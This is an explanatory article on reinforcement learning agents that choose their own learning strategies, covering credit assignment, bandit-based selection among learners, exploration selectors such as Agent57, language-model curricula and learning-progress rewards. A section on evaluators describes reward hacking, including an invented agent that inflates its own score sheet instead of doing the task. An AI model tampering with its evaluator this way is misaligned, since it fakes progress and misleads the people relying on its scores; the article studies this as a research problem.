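# Reinforcement learning agents that select and evaluate their own learning strategies

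## What it means for an agent to choose how it learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In most cases, a person fixes the learning method in advance and the program learns only what to do. A smaller group of programs also choose how to learn. They pick a learning algorithm, a practice task, a set of training data or a change to their own code, apply it, and receive a reward based on how much it helped. Researchers have proposed such systems since the 1980s. The latest are language models that write their own training data or edit the code around them.

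The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it deals with is its *environment*: a board game, say, or a simulated robot body. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment passes to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it acts, giving the probability of each action in each state. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the aim as finding the policy π with the highest value of

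$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of an episode (one run from start to finish), and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. 𝔼 is the average over the chance events in the episode. The agent sees only the reward that follows each action, not which action was correct. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to a state where the agent can get larger rewards.

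### The second level of decision

In the notation of Beck and colleagues, a reinforcement learning algorithm is a function $f$ that takes the data $D$ an agent has collected and returns the parameters $\phi$ of a policy, written as $\phi = f(D)$. Ordinarily a person writes $f$. When the agent can choose $f$, or some part of it, it has a second level of decision to make.

When an agent chooses how it learns, its action is a *learning strategy*, meaning any procedure that changes what the agent will do later. The strategy changes the *base learner*, the part of the agent that acts on the task, whereas an ordinary action changes something like a game board or the position of a robot arm. The *selector* is the part of the agent that decides which strategy to use next; papers also call it a meta-algorithm, a meta-controller or a meta-learner.

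In meta-reinforcement learning, which Beck and colleagues survey, an outer loop adjusts the learning algorithm and an inner loop runs it. They give the example of a robot chef. Engineers could train it in one kitchen and then retrain it in each new home, or they could train it across many kitchens so that it learns how to adapt to an unfamiliar one. Training across many kitchens needs much more data at the start, and the resulting algorithm may work poorly in kitchens unlike those it trained in. People also have to design the training environments instead of designing the algorithm directly, and they still decide which parts of the algorithm the outer loop can change.

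The robot chef can do its time-consuming learning before anyone depends on it. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, considered an agent that has a single life and no separate training period. They treated learning algorithms as actions that take time like any others and differ only in that they may also modify the policy. Time spent learning is then unavailable for earning reward, so a selector has to judge whether the learning is worth the reward given up.

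Whatever the setting, the agent goes round the same loop:

1. The selector chooses a learning strategy.
2. The agent applies the strategy, which changes the base learner.
3. An *evaluator* measures how useful the change was and returns a number, the *usefulness signal*. It may be later reward, a gain in skill, or a test score after the update.
4. The system divides the credit for that number among the earlier choices that may have contributed to it.
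5. The selector updates its preferences and chooses again.

Simple designs skip the fourth step and give all the credit to the most recent choice. A small invented game shows why this is a problem.

### Practice or preparation

The game has six rounds. In each round the agent either practises, which earns 2 points, or prepares, which earns no points but raises every later practice to 5 points. A second round of preparation adds nothing. Six rounds of practice earn 12 points, while one round of preparation followed by five of practice earns 25.

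| Round in which the agent prepares | Total points |
|---|---|
| Never | 12 |
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 6 | 10 |

Each round of delay in preparing lowers the total by 3 points, but preparing as late as the fifth round still earns slightly more than never preparing. A selector that looks only one round ahead never prepares, because in every round preparing earns 0 points and practising earns 2. Looking two rounds ahead would fix this, since preparing and then practising earns 5 points, while practising twice earns 4. In a real learning problem, nobody knows beforehand how many rounds ahead the selector needs to look.

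An agent with the foresight to prepare can still draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose it prepares in round one, perhaps by a random trial, then practices in the remaining rounds and collects 25 points. It has received 0 points after preparing and 5 after every practice. A selector that averages the reward immediately following each choice will therefore rate practice at 5 and preparation at 0, although the 13 points gained over constant practice are all due to the preparation. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* defines this problem, *credit assignment*, as determining which action was responsible for a reward or punishment, and warns that the action may have occurred much earlier. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1961 description of the difficulty: "each ultimate success is associated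 with a vast number of internal decisions". If the agent had changed its practice material in the same round as it prepared, it could not tell from the six scores alone which of the two had helped.

Schmidhuber and colleagues judge a change by the average reward per unit of time since the agent made it, including reward that arrives after later changes it may have helped make possible. In the game, this measure gives preparation credit if the agent waits before checking. Suppose an agent practises twice, at 2 points a round, and prepares in round three. If it checks immediately, its reward rate since the change is 0, and the preparation looks like a mistake. One round later the rate is 2.5, and by the end of the game it is 3.75. Schmidhuber and colleagues conclude that the agent cannot know in advance when to check, because the length of the delay is unknown. Their success-story algorithm,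 which undoes changes that have not raised the reward rate, lets the policy influence when the checks happen.

The selector that never prepares has a close counterpart in neural network training. The *learning rate* sets the size of each update to the network's parameters, and a program can tune it by choosing the value that most reduces the error one step later. According to the analysis in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), such a program cuts the rate drastically, which brings a quick gain in the directions where the error changes steeply. The best long-run schedule keeps the rate high, makes steady progress in the shallow directions and ends with a far lower error. In experiments on neural networks, the program also cut the rate early and ended with a poor result. The bias arises only when the updates are noisy and the error is unevenly curved;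 if either condition is absent, the short-sighted schedule is also the best one.

This bias may not affect every learning strategy. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) notes that researchers have seen it mainly in settings such as the learning rate, which govern how fast training approaches a solution. Several projects that adjusted other parts of the training process found no significant bias. How far ahead a selector needs to look seems to depend on what it is selecting.

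### What the designs vary in

The designs differ first in what counts as a strategy. It may be one number, such as the learning rate, or a whole learning algorithm, a practice task, a body of training text or a rewritten program. For agents built on language models, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates changes to the model's parameters from changes to the scaffolding, meaning the instructions and code that surround the model. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, add two more targets, the environment in which the agent trains and the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, which they call the improver.

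The selector may itself be fixed or learned. A person can write it as an unchanging rule. It can also be a bandit method, which learns by trial and error which of several options works best. Or it can be part of the very policy that it changes, as in the 1997 work, which has no built-in separation between learning and learning to learn. Liu, Feng and colleagues caution that an agent can become better at its tasks without becoming better at producing further improvements, so rising scores alone are not evidence that the selector has learned anything.

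The evaluator, which supplies the usefulness signal, can be the environment, a test set, a fixed program or the agent itself. The choice matters because a selector pursues whatever the evaluator measures. Suppose the game also let the agent spend a round altering its own score sheet, which adds 6 points to the sheet but earns nothing. Six rounds of this would put 36 points on the sheet, compared with 25 for the best honest plan, so a selector that uses only the sheet will settle on altering it.

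This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines "poor" as earning less true reward than some base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. If the base policy is constant practice, doctoring the score sheet counts as reward hacking, because it earns 0 true points while constant practice earns 12.

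Skalse and colleagues also asked when a proxy reward is safe, meaning that raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that if the agent can adopt any policy, including randomised ones, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward cannot guide learning. A designer can restrict the agent's policies or prevent it from tampering with the evaluator, but cannot count on finding a usefulness signal that stays safe however hard the agent optimises it.

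### When choosing counts as learning to learn

Many programs adjust their own learning in some way, but not all of them learn to learn under the demanding definition given by Schmidhuber and colleagues. The learner must be able to evaluate and compare learning methods, measure how early learning affects later learning, and use those measurements to select useful strategies and discard the others. They expressly exclude algorithms that improve by luck, never measure the effect on later learning, or have no explicit method for turning their measurements into better strategies.

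Most systems that fail to qualify fail the second requirement. A program that tunes its learning rate by the error one step ahead compares alternatives and acts on the result, but it fails because it doesn't measure later learning. The selector that never prepares fails for the same reason. Schmidhuber and colleagues held that no earlier system passed when judged by how fast it gained reward. They mention Douglas Lenat's concept-discovery program, which needed a person to step in occasionally to define which concepts were interesting.

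Liu and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, divide the ability differently. They borrow the term metacognition from psychology, where it means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, and split it into three parts. *Metacognitive knowledge* is the agent's assessment of its abilities, the tasks and the available learning strategies. *Metacognitive planning* is deciding what to learn and how. *Metacognitive evaluation* is reflecting on past learning to improve future learning. In the six-round game, an agent would need to estimate what preparation does, decide to prepare early, and be able to tell afterwards whether doing so had helped.

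Their main distinction applies to all three. A process is *extrinsic* if people designed it and it stays fixed, and *intrinsic* if the agent itself adapts it. Liu and Van Der Schaar find that existing self-improving agents rely mostly on extrinsic processes. They object that a fixed loop generalises poorly beyond the tasks its designers had in mind and fails to keep pace as the agent becomes more capable. Since human supervision is costly to scale, they conclude that sustained and general self-improvement requires intrinsic metacognition, and they think many of the ingredients already exist. They would keep people involved, and treat the division of work between humans and agents as an open problem.

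The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same system. The success-story algorithm is a fixed program that people wrote, so by the 2025 definition an important part of the 1997 agent's evaluation is extrinsic. The 1997 definition does not depend on who wrote the procedure. Conversely, a language model that writes thoughtful notes on its study habits and revises its plan accordingly looks metacognitive by the 2025 definition, but it would not meet the 1997 definition unless something measured whether the revised plan led to faster learning later.

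The word "require" in Liu and Van Der Schaar's title is stronger than their evidence. Their position paper rests on case studies of existing agents, with no controlled comparison of fixed and adaptable loops. They also acknowledge that a model may hallucinate its self-assessment, and that an agent in charge of its own learning may get stuck in unproductive loops or hack its reward. The claim about ingredients looks optimistic as well. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) review the research and conclude that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition. They cite systematic overconfidence and weak judgement of what the models know and where to direct effort. They also note that many papers use "metacognition" to mean only that a model revises its own output.

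A later experiment in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the argument. It compared an agent that could rewrite its own improvement procedure with a version whose procedure stayed fixed. At predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, the adaptable version reached a median test score of 0.710 over five runs and the fixed one 0.0. At designing reward functions for a simulated robot, the scores were 0.372 and 0.213. The first gap somewhat overstates the adaptable version's advantage, because the starting agent scored zero only for answering in the wrong format. An older system, whose fixed procedure people had tailored to each task, is a better comparison. It scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the adaptable agent's lead over it was not statistically significant. The adaptable procedure therefore beat a crude fixed one and roughly matched a well-made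 one. This makes it useful where nobody has time to tailor a procedure, but it does not show that self-improvement requires an adaptable one. In these runs, the agent also could not change how new versions were scored or the rule for choosing which versions to build on.

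## Choosing among several learning algorithms while learning

The simplest selector chooses among learning algorithms without changing them. A person assembles a fixed *portfolio* of learners, such as copies of one algorithm with different learning rates or neural network sizes. Before each episode, the selector picks a learner, whose current policy controls the whole episode. The selector uses the episode's total reward as the usefulness signal.

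This looks like a *multi-armed bandit* problem, which takes its name from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull gives information about one machine only, so the gambler has to balance trying uncertain machines against using the best one so far. The reward lost by not playing the best machine from the start is the *regret*. A standard method, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each option $k$ the score

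$$\bar{x}_k + \sqrt{\xi\,\frac{\ln n}{n_k}}$$

and plays the option with the highest score. Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_k$ is the number of times it has had a turn, $n$ is the number of turns overall, and ξ sets how much to explore. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an option collects trials and slowly grows while the option waits, so even a poor option gets another chance eventually. When every machine pays out from a fixed distribution, UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns.

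### Why slot-machine methods misjudge learners

The assumption behind that guarantee does not hold for learners. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, explain that a learner's expected reward changes whenever it updates its policy, and that the best learner early in training may not be the best one later.

In an invented example, learner A earns 5 points in every episode, while learner B starts at 1 point and gains another point for every ten episodes it controls, up to a ceiling of 10. If each ran alone, both would have collected 450 points after 90 episodes, and B would earn twice as much as A from then on. But a bandit that tries each of them ten times records averages of 5 and 1, and gives most of the following episodes to A. B improves only when it plays, so it now improves slowly. Its average also lags behind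 its current ability. After fifty episodes B is about to overtake A, but its average over those episodes is only 3.

### Freezing the learners

Laroche and Féraud (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Selection*, restored the bandit's assumption of stationary rewards by keeping each learner's policy fixed within an epoch. Their method, ESBAS, divides a run into epochs, with epoch β lasting $2^\beta$ episodes (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

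1. At the start of an epoch, every learner trains on all the episodes collected so far, whichever learner controlled them, and produces a policy.
2. The policies then stay frozen until the epoch ends.
3. A fresh UCB bandit, with no memory of earlier epochs, chooses which frozen policy controls each episode.
4. The new episodes join the shared pool, and the next epoch begins.

Each policy has a fixed distribution of returns within an epoch, so ordinary bandit theory applies. Because each epoch starts a new bandit, a learner's early failures do not count against it once it has improved. Telling apart two policies whose average returns differ by Δ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ episodes, so the growing epochs help distinguish policies with similar returns. The drawback is that the policies are frozen during each epoch, and by its end they have learned from only about half of the episodes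 in the pool.

The guarantee bounds what Laroche and Féraud call the short-sighted pseudo-regret. This is the expected return of the best policy available at each episode minus that of the policy the selector chose, summed over $T$ episodes. Under their assumptions, if two learners settle at different levels of performance, it grows no faster than $\log^2(T)/\Delta$, where Δ is now the final gap between them. If the gap instead shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, an epoch is too short to identify the better learner, but choosing the worse one then loses little return.

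The name "short-sighted" is accurate because ESBAS does not try to improve the learners' training. It would never give an episode to a weak learner just because the data might help the others later. The selector that never prepares in the six-round game has the same limitation.

Laroche and Féraud first tested ESBAS on a negotiation game in which a dialogue system and a simulated user had to agree on one of four options. The learners used the same algorithm but different descriptions of the dialogue's state. With one pair of learners, ESBAS's regret, averaged over 1,000 runs, was 90 points lower than that of the better learner used throughout. A selector can beat every learner in its portfolio because the better learner varies from run to run, depending on the data collected.

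In a second pairing, ESBAS chose between a learning algorithm and a policy that never changed. It earned 5,361 points more than the fixed policy but less than the learning algorithm would have earned alone, because the bandit restarted each epoch and tested the fixed policy again. Keeping that policy's record from one epoch to the next solved the problem.

For learners that update after every step, Laroche and Féraud replaced the epochs with a sliding window, so that the bandit uses only the most recent half of its choices. This variant, SSBAS, has no proven convergence bound. They tested it on a small grid where an agent collects fruit under very noisy rewards, with learning rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 to choose from. The selector favoured 0.5 at first, then 0.01 and finally 0.001. This order makes sense because large updates spread information quickly and small ones average out the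 noise. After a million episodes, it needed half a step less per episode than the best fixed rate. On the Atari game Q*bert, it chose among six networks and ended with a better policy than any of them alone, but they ran this experiment only once and warn that the improvement may be due to chance.

### Balancing regret

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020), in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*, instead let the learners keep learning and change what the selector compares. They estimate the total reward each learner has lost relative to the best policy, and always play the learner with the smallest loss. A learner's total can be small because it plays well or because it has hardly played, so the same rule selects both good learners and those that are still uncertain. A poor learner's total jumps each time it plays, so it then has to wait for the others' totals to catch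 up.

Nobody knows the value of the best policy, so the 2020 method estimates it from a user-supplied bound on the best learner's regret. If the bound holds, the selector's total regret is at most the number of learners times the largest value of the bound. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also proved that a selector generally cannot come close to the best possible regret without either this kind of prior knowledge or direct access to the underlying actions. Even then, its regret must in general grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, including when one of the learners would do much better alone.

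Bounds from theory are usually far too loose to be of much use here. Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2024), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, therefore estimate each learner's regret from the rewards it actually receives. They define the *regret coefficient* of learner $i$ after $k$ turns as

$$d^i_{(k)} = \max\left\{\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left(v^\star - v^i_{(\ell)}\right)}{\sqrt{k}},\; d_{\min}\right\}$$

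where $v^\star$ is the value of the best policy, $v^i_{(\ell)}$ is the value of the policy the learner used on its $\ell$-th turn, and $d_{\min}$ is a small floor. The coefficient is thus the learner's total loss divided by the square root of its number of turns. Dividing by the square root suits learners that improve, since for many good algorithms the total loss grows at about that rate.

Their first algorithm, D³RB, starts every learner's estimated coefficient $\hat{d}_i$ at the floor. It then computes a *balancing potential*, an estimated upper limit on the learner's regret so far:

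$$\phi_i = \hat{d}_i\sqrt{n_i}$$

In each round the learner with the smallest potential plays, and only that learner updates. The selector then checks whether its estimate for that learner is still believable. The estimate is too small if

$$\frac{\hat{u}_i}{n_i} + \frac{\hat{d}_i}{\sqrt{n_i}} + \epsilon_i \;\le\; \max_j\left(\frac{\hat{u}_j}{n_j} - \epsilon_j\right)$$

where $\hat{u}_i$ is the learner's total reward and the ε terms are allowances for luck, which shrink as turns accumulate. The left side is the most the best policy could be worth if the estimate were right. The right side is the least it could be worth, given how well some learner has already done. If the two contradict each other, the selector doubles $\hat{d}_i$ and recomputes the potential.

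Here are three rounds with invented numbers. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the allowance for luck is a flat 0.05. Learner A has had 16 turns with an average reward of 0.80, learner B 15 turns with an average of 0.46, and learner C only 4 turns with an average of 0.15. The coefficient is 1 for A and B, and 2 for C because C has already failed one check.

| Round | Who plays, and reward | Potential of A | Potential of B | Potential of C |
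|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4.00 | 3.87 | 4.00 |
| 1 | B, 0.1 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | C, 0.6 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.47 |
| 3 | A, 0.8 | 4.12 | 8.00 | 4.47 |

In round 1, B has the smallest potential and plays badly, so its average drops to 0.44. The left side of the check is now 0.44 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.74, which is less than the right side, 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. B therefore fails, its coefficient doubles to 2 and its potential rises to 8. A and C are now tied for the smallest potential, and C happens to be chosen for round 2. C has a poor average but passes the check, because five turns are too little evidence against it. A plays round 3 and would play the next three rounds before its potential matched C's. If no coefficient changes again, B has to wait until A has had 64 turns and C has had 16.

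Pacchiano and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where δ is a failure probability chosen by the user, D³RB's total regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \tilde{O}\left(\bar{d}_\star M\sqrt{T} + \bar{d}_\star^{\,2}\sqrt{MT}\right)$$

$M$ is the number of learners, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Each learner has a highest coefficient that it reaches during the run, and $\bar{d}_\star$ is the smallest of these. The selector's loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a run four times as long has half the average loss per round. A selector that knew the best learner in advance would lose about $\bar{d}_\star\sqrt{T}$. Not knowing it multiplies the loss by roughly $M + \bar{d}_\star\sqrt{M}$.

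The guarantee is weak for learners that start slowly, because heavy early losses raise a learner's coefficient, which is squared in the bound. D³RB's estimate of this coefficient can double but never fall. Pacchiano and colleagues' second algorithm, ED²RB, re-estimates the coefficient directly after each turn, so the estimate can fall if the learner improves. Both algorithms still judge learners against the best average seen so far. In the earlier example, nothing in the data shows that A's 5 points are a poor result until B has had enough turns to beat them.

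D³RB or ED²RB had the lowest regret in five of six simulated bandit problems. UCB had the lowest regret in the sixth, with 918 against 1,413 for ED²RB. When the portfolio consisted of identical copies of one unreliable algorithm, D³RB's regret was 431 and UCB's was 574, while a selector that always chose the algorithm with the best average reached 6,404. These problems are much simpler than training a neural network to control a robot.

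### Selecting learning rates and networks

*Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2024) tested the harder case with ten copies of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated humanoid. The copies' learning rates ranged from 0.01 down to 0.0000005. Six selectors each chose among the copies in three runs. D³RB and ED²RB gained the most reward. UCB settled on a rate that worked well early and kept it after another rate had become better, as the argument about slow starters predicts. EXP3, a bandit method designed for changing rewards, kept selecting all ten copies often and did only moderately well.

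Balancing also limits how much reward is lost to bad settings. Suppose a poor learner loses a constant amount Δ per episode, while the best learner's total loss grows as $d\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ episodes. Balancing keeps the two totals level, so the poor learner runs for at most about $d\sqrt{N}/\Delta$ episodes. Ordinary tuning would give each rate its own full run. Afshar and Pacchiano trained each rate separately for about a tenth of the total episodes and found that D³RB had mostly chosen the rates that did well alone. This comparison does not measure how much reward was lost by selecting among rates instead of using the best one from start to finish.

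Their 2025 experiments come closer to doing so. The portfolio held three network designs for playing four Atari games, and each design also trained alone. D³RB performed about as well as the best design alone, although that design controlled only 41% to 58% of D³RB's episodes. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best design controlled 41% and the runner-up 40%, so the selector had barely distinguished them. Afshar and Pacchiano state that each learner's share is proportional to $1/d^2$, but their proof supports this only up to constant factors, because the algorithm keeps the potentials within a factor of three of one another rather than equal.

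They also used selection to guard against unlucky training runs. If training fails with probability γ, then $M$ independent copies all fail with probability $\gamma^M$. With a 30% failure rate, three copies cut the chance of total failure to 2.7%, and the selector can move its episodes to whichever copy succeeds. However, the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of copies.

### Shared and separate experience

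ESBAS trains every learner on every episode, while D³RB passes each episode only to the learner that controlled it. Both arrangements bias the comparison.

When each learner trains only on the experience it collects, its score depends on both how good the algorithm is and how much it has been trained. The selector picks the early leader more often, so its lead tends to grow. The data is also split among the learners, so ten learners with equal shares would each train on a tenth of it. Regret balancing reduces the first problem by returning to learners that were rarely selected, but the agent loses reward each time it does this.

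Shared experience lets a slow starter improve while another learner is in control. In the example of A and B, if B learned as much from A's episodes as from its own, it would be ready to take over after 50 episodes without having lost a point. But B often learns less from A's episodes, because they show what happens when A acts and may never reach the situations in which B's policy would do better. Sharing therefore favours learners that can learn well from other policies' data. It also hides the contribution of a learner that explores, because its own episodes earn little reward while the others learn from them and earn more.

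Sharing episodes has practical limits too. It requires *off-policy* learners, which can learn from episodes that a different policy produced. The learning-rate experiments could not simply have pooled their episodes, because PPO is *on-policy* and needs fresh data from its own policy. Every learner in a shared portfolio also has to train all the time, which is why Laroche and Féraud managed only one run of Q*bert. But they suggest that a mixture of policies produces less repetitive data, which may partly explain how their selectors beat every learner in the portfolio.

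*Importance sampling* offers a compromise. It reweights an episode that policy $i$ produced according to how likely policy $j$ would have been to take the same actions:

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Multiplying the episode's return by this ratio gives an estimate of $j$'s return that is correct on average, as long as $i$ has some chance of taking every action that $j$ might take. But over a long episode the ratio can become very large or close to zero, so a few episodes may dominate the estimate. Afshar and Pacchiano leave the theory of sharing data this way to future work.

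### Choosing how to explore

A selector can also choose among exploration strategies for a single learner. *Learning Exploration Strategies in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hester, Lopes and Stone, 2013) presents LEO, an agent that learns one model of its environment and has several strategies for exploring it. One strategy directs the agent only toward reward. Others direct it toward unvisited states, unfamiliar states, or states where parts of the model predict different outcomes.

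LEO picks a strategy every ten steps, favouring those with higher weights. Throughout the episode it also tracks $s_e$, the probability that each strategy $e$ would have taken the same actions. At the end, it moves every strategy's weight $w_e$ towards the episode's normalised return $\hat{J}$:

$$w_e \leftarrow w_e + \eta\,\frac{s_e}{\sum_f s_f}\left(\hat{J} - w_e\right)$$

The learning rate η sets the total size of the adjustment, and each strategy receives a share according to how well it matches the agent's behaviour. If two strategies had likelihoods of 0.03 and 0.01, the first would get three quarters of the adjustment, regardless of which one LEO had followed. One episode can therefore provide evidence about several strategies.

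Hester and colleagues compared LEO with six fixed settings in five small simulated worlds. Judged by reward in the final five episodes, LEO came first in only two worlds but had the best average, −101.3 against −156.5 for the best fixed setting. Its average was higher because it avoided very low scores. Seeking disagreement in the model worked best in a world where the agent had to find fuel, scoring −86.1 to LEO's −127.4. In a world of keys and locked doors, the same strategy scored −1,794.1 and LEO scored −10.2.

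LEO scores a strategy by the reward the agent earns while following it. Hester and colleagues acknowledge that the reward earned afterwards would be a better measure, but they aimed to maximise reward during learning, and the alternatives would have required separate test episodes. Exploration whose benefits come later can therefore score poorly, like preparation in the six-round game.

DeepMind's Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) has the best-known selector of this kind. It was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set. It trained 32 policies, each with its own exploration rate, which sets the weight given to novelty, and discount factor, which sets the weight given to distant rewards. An earlier agent, Never Give Up, had given all its policies equal time, whereas Agent57 used a bandit to choose the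 policy for each episode.

The policies share their networks and a common store of experience, so none has to learn from scratch. Many copies of the agent play at once, and each has its own UCB bandit that uses only the last 160 episodes and picks a policy at random half the time. The bandits rate policies by the undiscounted game score, excluding the novelty bonus, which would have favoured policies that wander.

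In some games, including Gravitar and Beam Rider, the selector began with exploratory policies that favored near-term rewards and later moved to policies that explored less and gave more weight to later rewards. In Skiing, where the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end, it soon settled on a very high discount factor. An older agent with the discount factor fixed at that value also beat the human benchmark in Skiing, but using the same value for every game made training unstable, and the selector removed the need for a single compromise value.

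The selector accounts for only part of Agent57's success. On ten difficult games, adding it to the older agent raised the score, capped at human level, by nearly 20 percentage points. The gain was smaller for a version of Never Give Up that already had separate networks for game reward and novelty. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the benchmark in Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) started from Agent57 to try to reduce the amount of play needed.

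### Bandits in language-model training

Recent work applies the same idea to training language models, where the options are usually sets of problems. In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a bandit to choose which categories of problem, such as difficulty levels or types of puzzle, a model practises during reinforcement learning. There is only one learner, so practice on one category leaves less time for the others, and every choice changes the same model.

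Their usefulness signal is the average size of the *advantage*, which measures how far an answer's reward is above or below the model's average on the same problem. Larger advantages generally cause larger updates to the model. With right-or-wrong rewards and the normalisation Chen and colleagues mainly used, a problem the model solves with probability $p$ has an expected signal of $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.6 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. The bandit keeps a running average of this signal for each category, weighted towards recent results, and samples categories with higher averages more often.

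The signal takes almost no extra computation, since training already produces the advantages. But it measures the likely size of an update, not whether the update helped. A category on which the model guesses correctly half the time gets the highest signal even if the model learns nothing from practicing it. Learning progress signals, which are based on measured improvement, address this more directly.

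Chen and colleagues compared the method with random ordering on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on puzzles harder than those in training and on three mathematics tests.

| Test | 3B, random | 3B, bandit | 7B, random | 7B, bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic) | 0.479 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.555 |
| Zebra (logic) | 0.285 | 0.345 | 0.321 | 0.355 |
| ARC-1D (finding a rule) | 0.313 | 0.381 | 0.436 | 0.418 |
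| MATH500 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.774 | 0.761 |
| AMC22-23 | 0.345 | 0.351 | 0.486 | 0.511 |
| AIME24 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.175 |

The bandit was ahead on every test with the smaller model but on only half of them with the larger one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already learn from hard problems and needs less guidance. The smaller model's gain of a third on AIME24 amounts to less than one extra correct answer, because the test has only 30 problems. The case for the bandit is stronger when a model trains on several kinds of puzzle at once. With nine categories (three puzzle types at three difficulty levels), accuracy on the hardest ARC-1D puzzles rose from 0.251 to 0.327. Performance on hard Countdown puzzles collapsed partway through training under random ordering but stayed stable under the bandit.

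*Actor-Curator* (2026) also uses bandits to build a curriculum for this kind of training, basing its choices on policy improvement. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes other uses, such as adjusting the mixture of datasets during finetuning. One method in the survey decides which of several models to continue finetuning on a limited budget. It predicts each model's performance over further training steps and combines UCB with a test for sudden changes. A selector that predicts improvement could, in principle, choose a slow-starting learner before it overtakes the others, but only if the learner's early results contain some sign of its later improvement.

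## Rewarding an agent for learning progress

Chen and colleagues reward the likely size of an update, while other designs reward improvement directly. *Learning progress* is the recent change in an agent's measured competence, and a selector guided by it gives the agent more of whatever it is currently getting better at.

Let $C_t(g)$ be the agent's competence at goal $g$ after $t$ trials, for instance its probability of success. Ideally a selector would know how much the agent will gain from the next $k$ trials. Nobody can measure that in advance, so most systems use the gain over the last $k$ trials instead:

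$$LP_t(g) = C_t(g) - C_{t-k}(g)$$

If the agent's success rate on a goal has risen from 20% to 50%, progress is 0.3. Progress is 0 for a goal the agent always reaches and for one it never reaches, so the selector skips goals that are too easy or too hard without anyone rating their difficulty. It also skips a task on which the agent guesses right half the time and never improves.

Some systems use the absolute value of progress, so that a loss attracts as much practice as a gain of the same size. Otherwise, a skill that falls from 90% to 60% would have a progress of −0.3, and a selector that prefers high values would neglect it just when it needs practice. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes the absolute value as the usual choice, with the curriculum giving priority to the tasks that have improved or deteriorated most.

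### Why an agent gets stuck in front of noise

Researchers began rewarding learning progress to fix a problem with rewarding prediction errors. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, reviews two decades of agents that earn reward for learning about their surroundings, starting with one he described in 1990. That agent received extra reward wherever its predictions were wrong, on the optimistic assumption that it would learn most there. He illustrates the flaw in this assumption with red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new pattern that the agent can easily learn, and each blue box holds a source of random noise, which it cannot learn to predict.

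Suppose the blue box produces fair coin flips, coded as 0 and 1. The best prediction is always 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. Suppose also that the error in the red box starts slightly lower, at 0.24, and halves with each visit.

| Visit | Error, noise | Error, pattern | Fall in error, noise | Fall in error, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
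| 3 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

An agent rewarded for its error prefers the noise from the start, and its preference grows as it learns the pattern. If the agent is instead rewarded for reducing its error, it gets no reward from the noise. It studies the pattern until little is left to learn, and its best choice is then to open another red box.

Researchers now call this trap the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration amid such noise as an open problem, and its proposed solution is again to reward the model's improvement. That improvement remains hard to measure. *Subjective functions* (2025) points out that errors in predicting raw sensory input can be very noisy, and a small downward trend is hard to see in noisy data.

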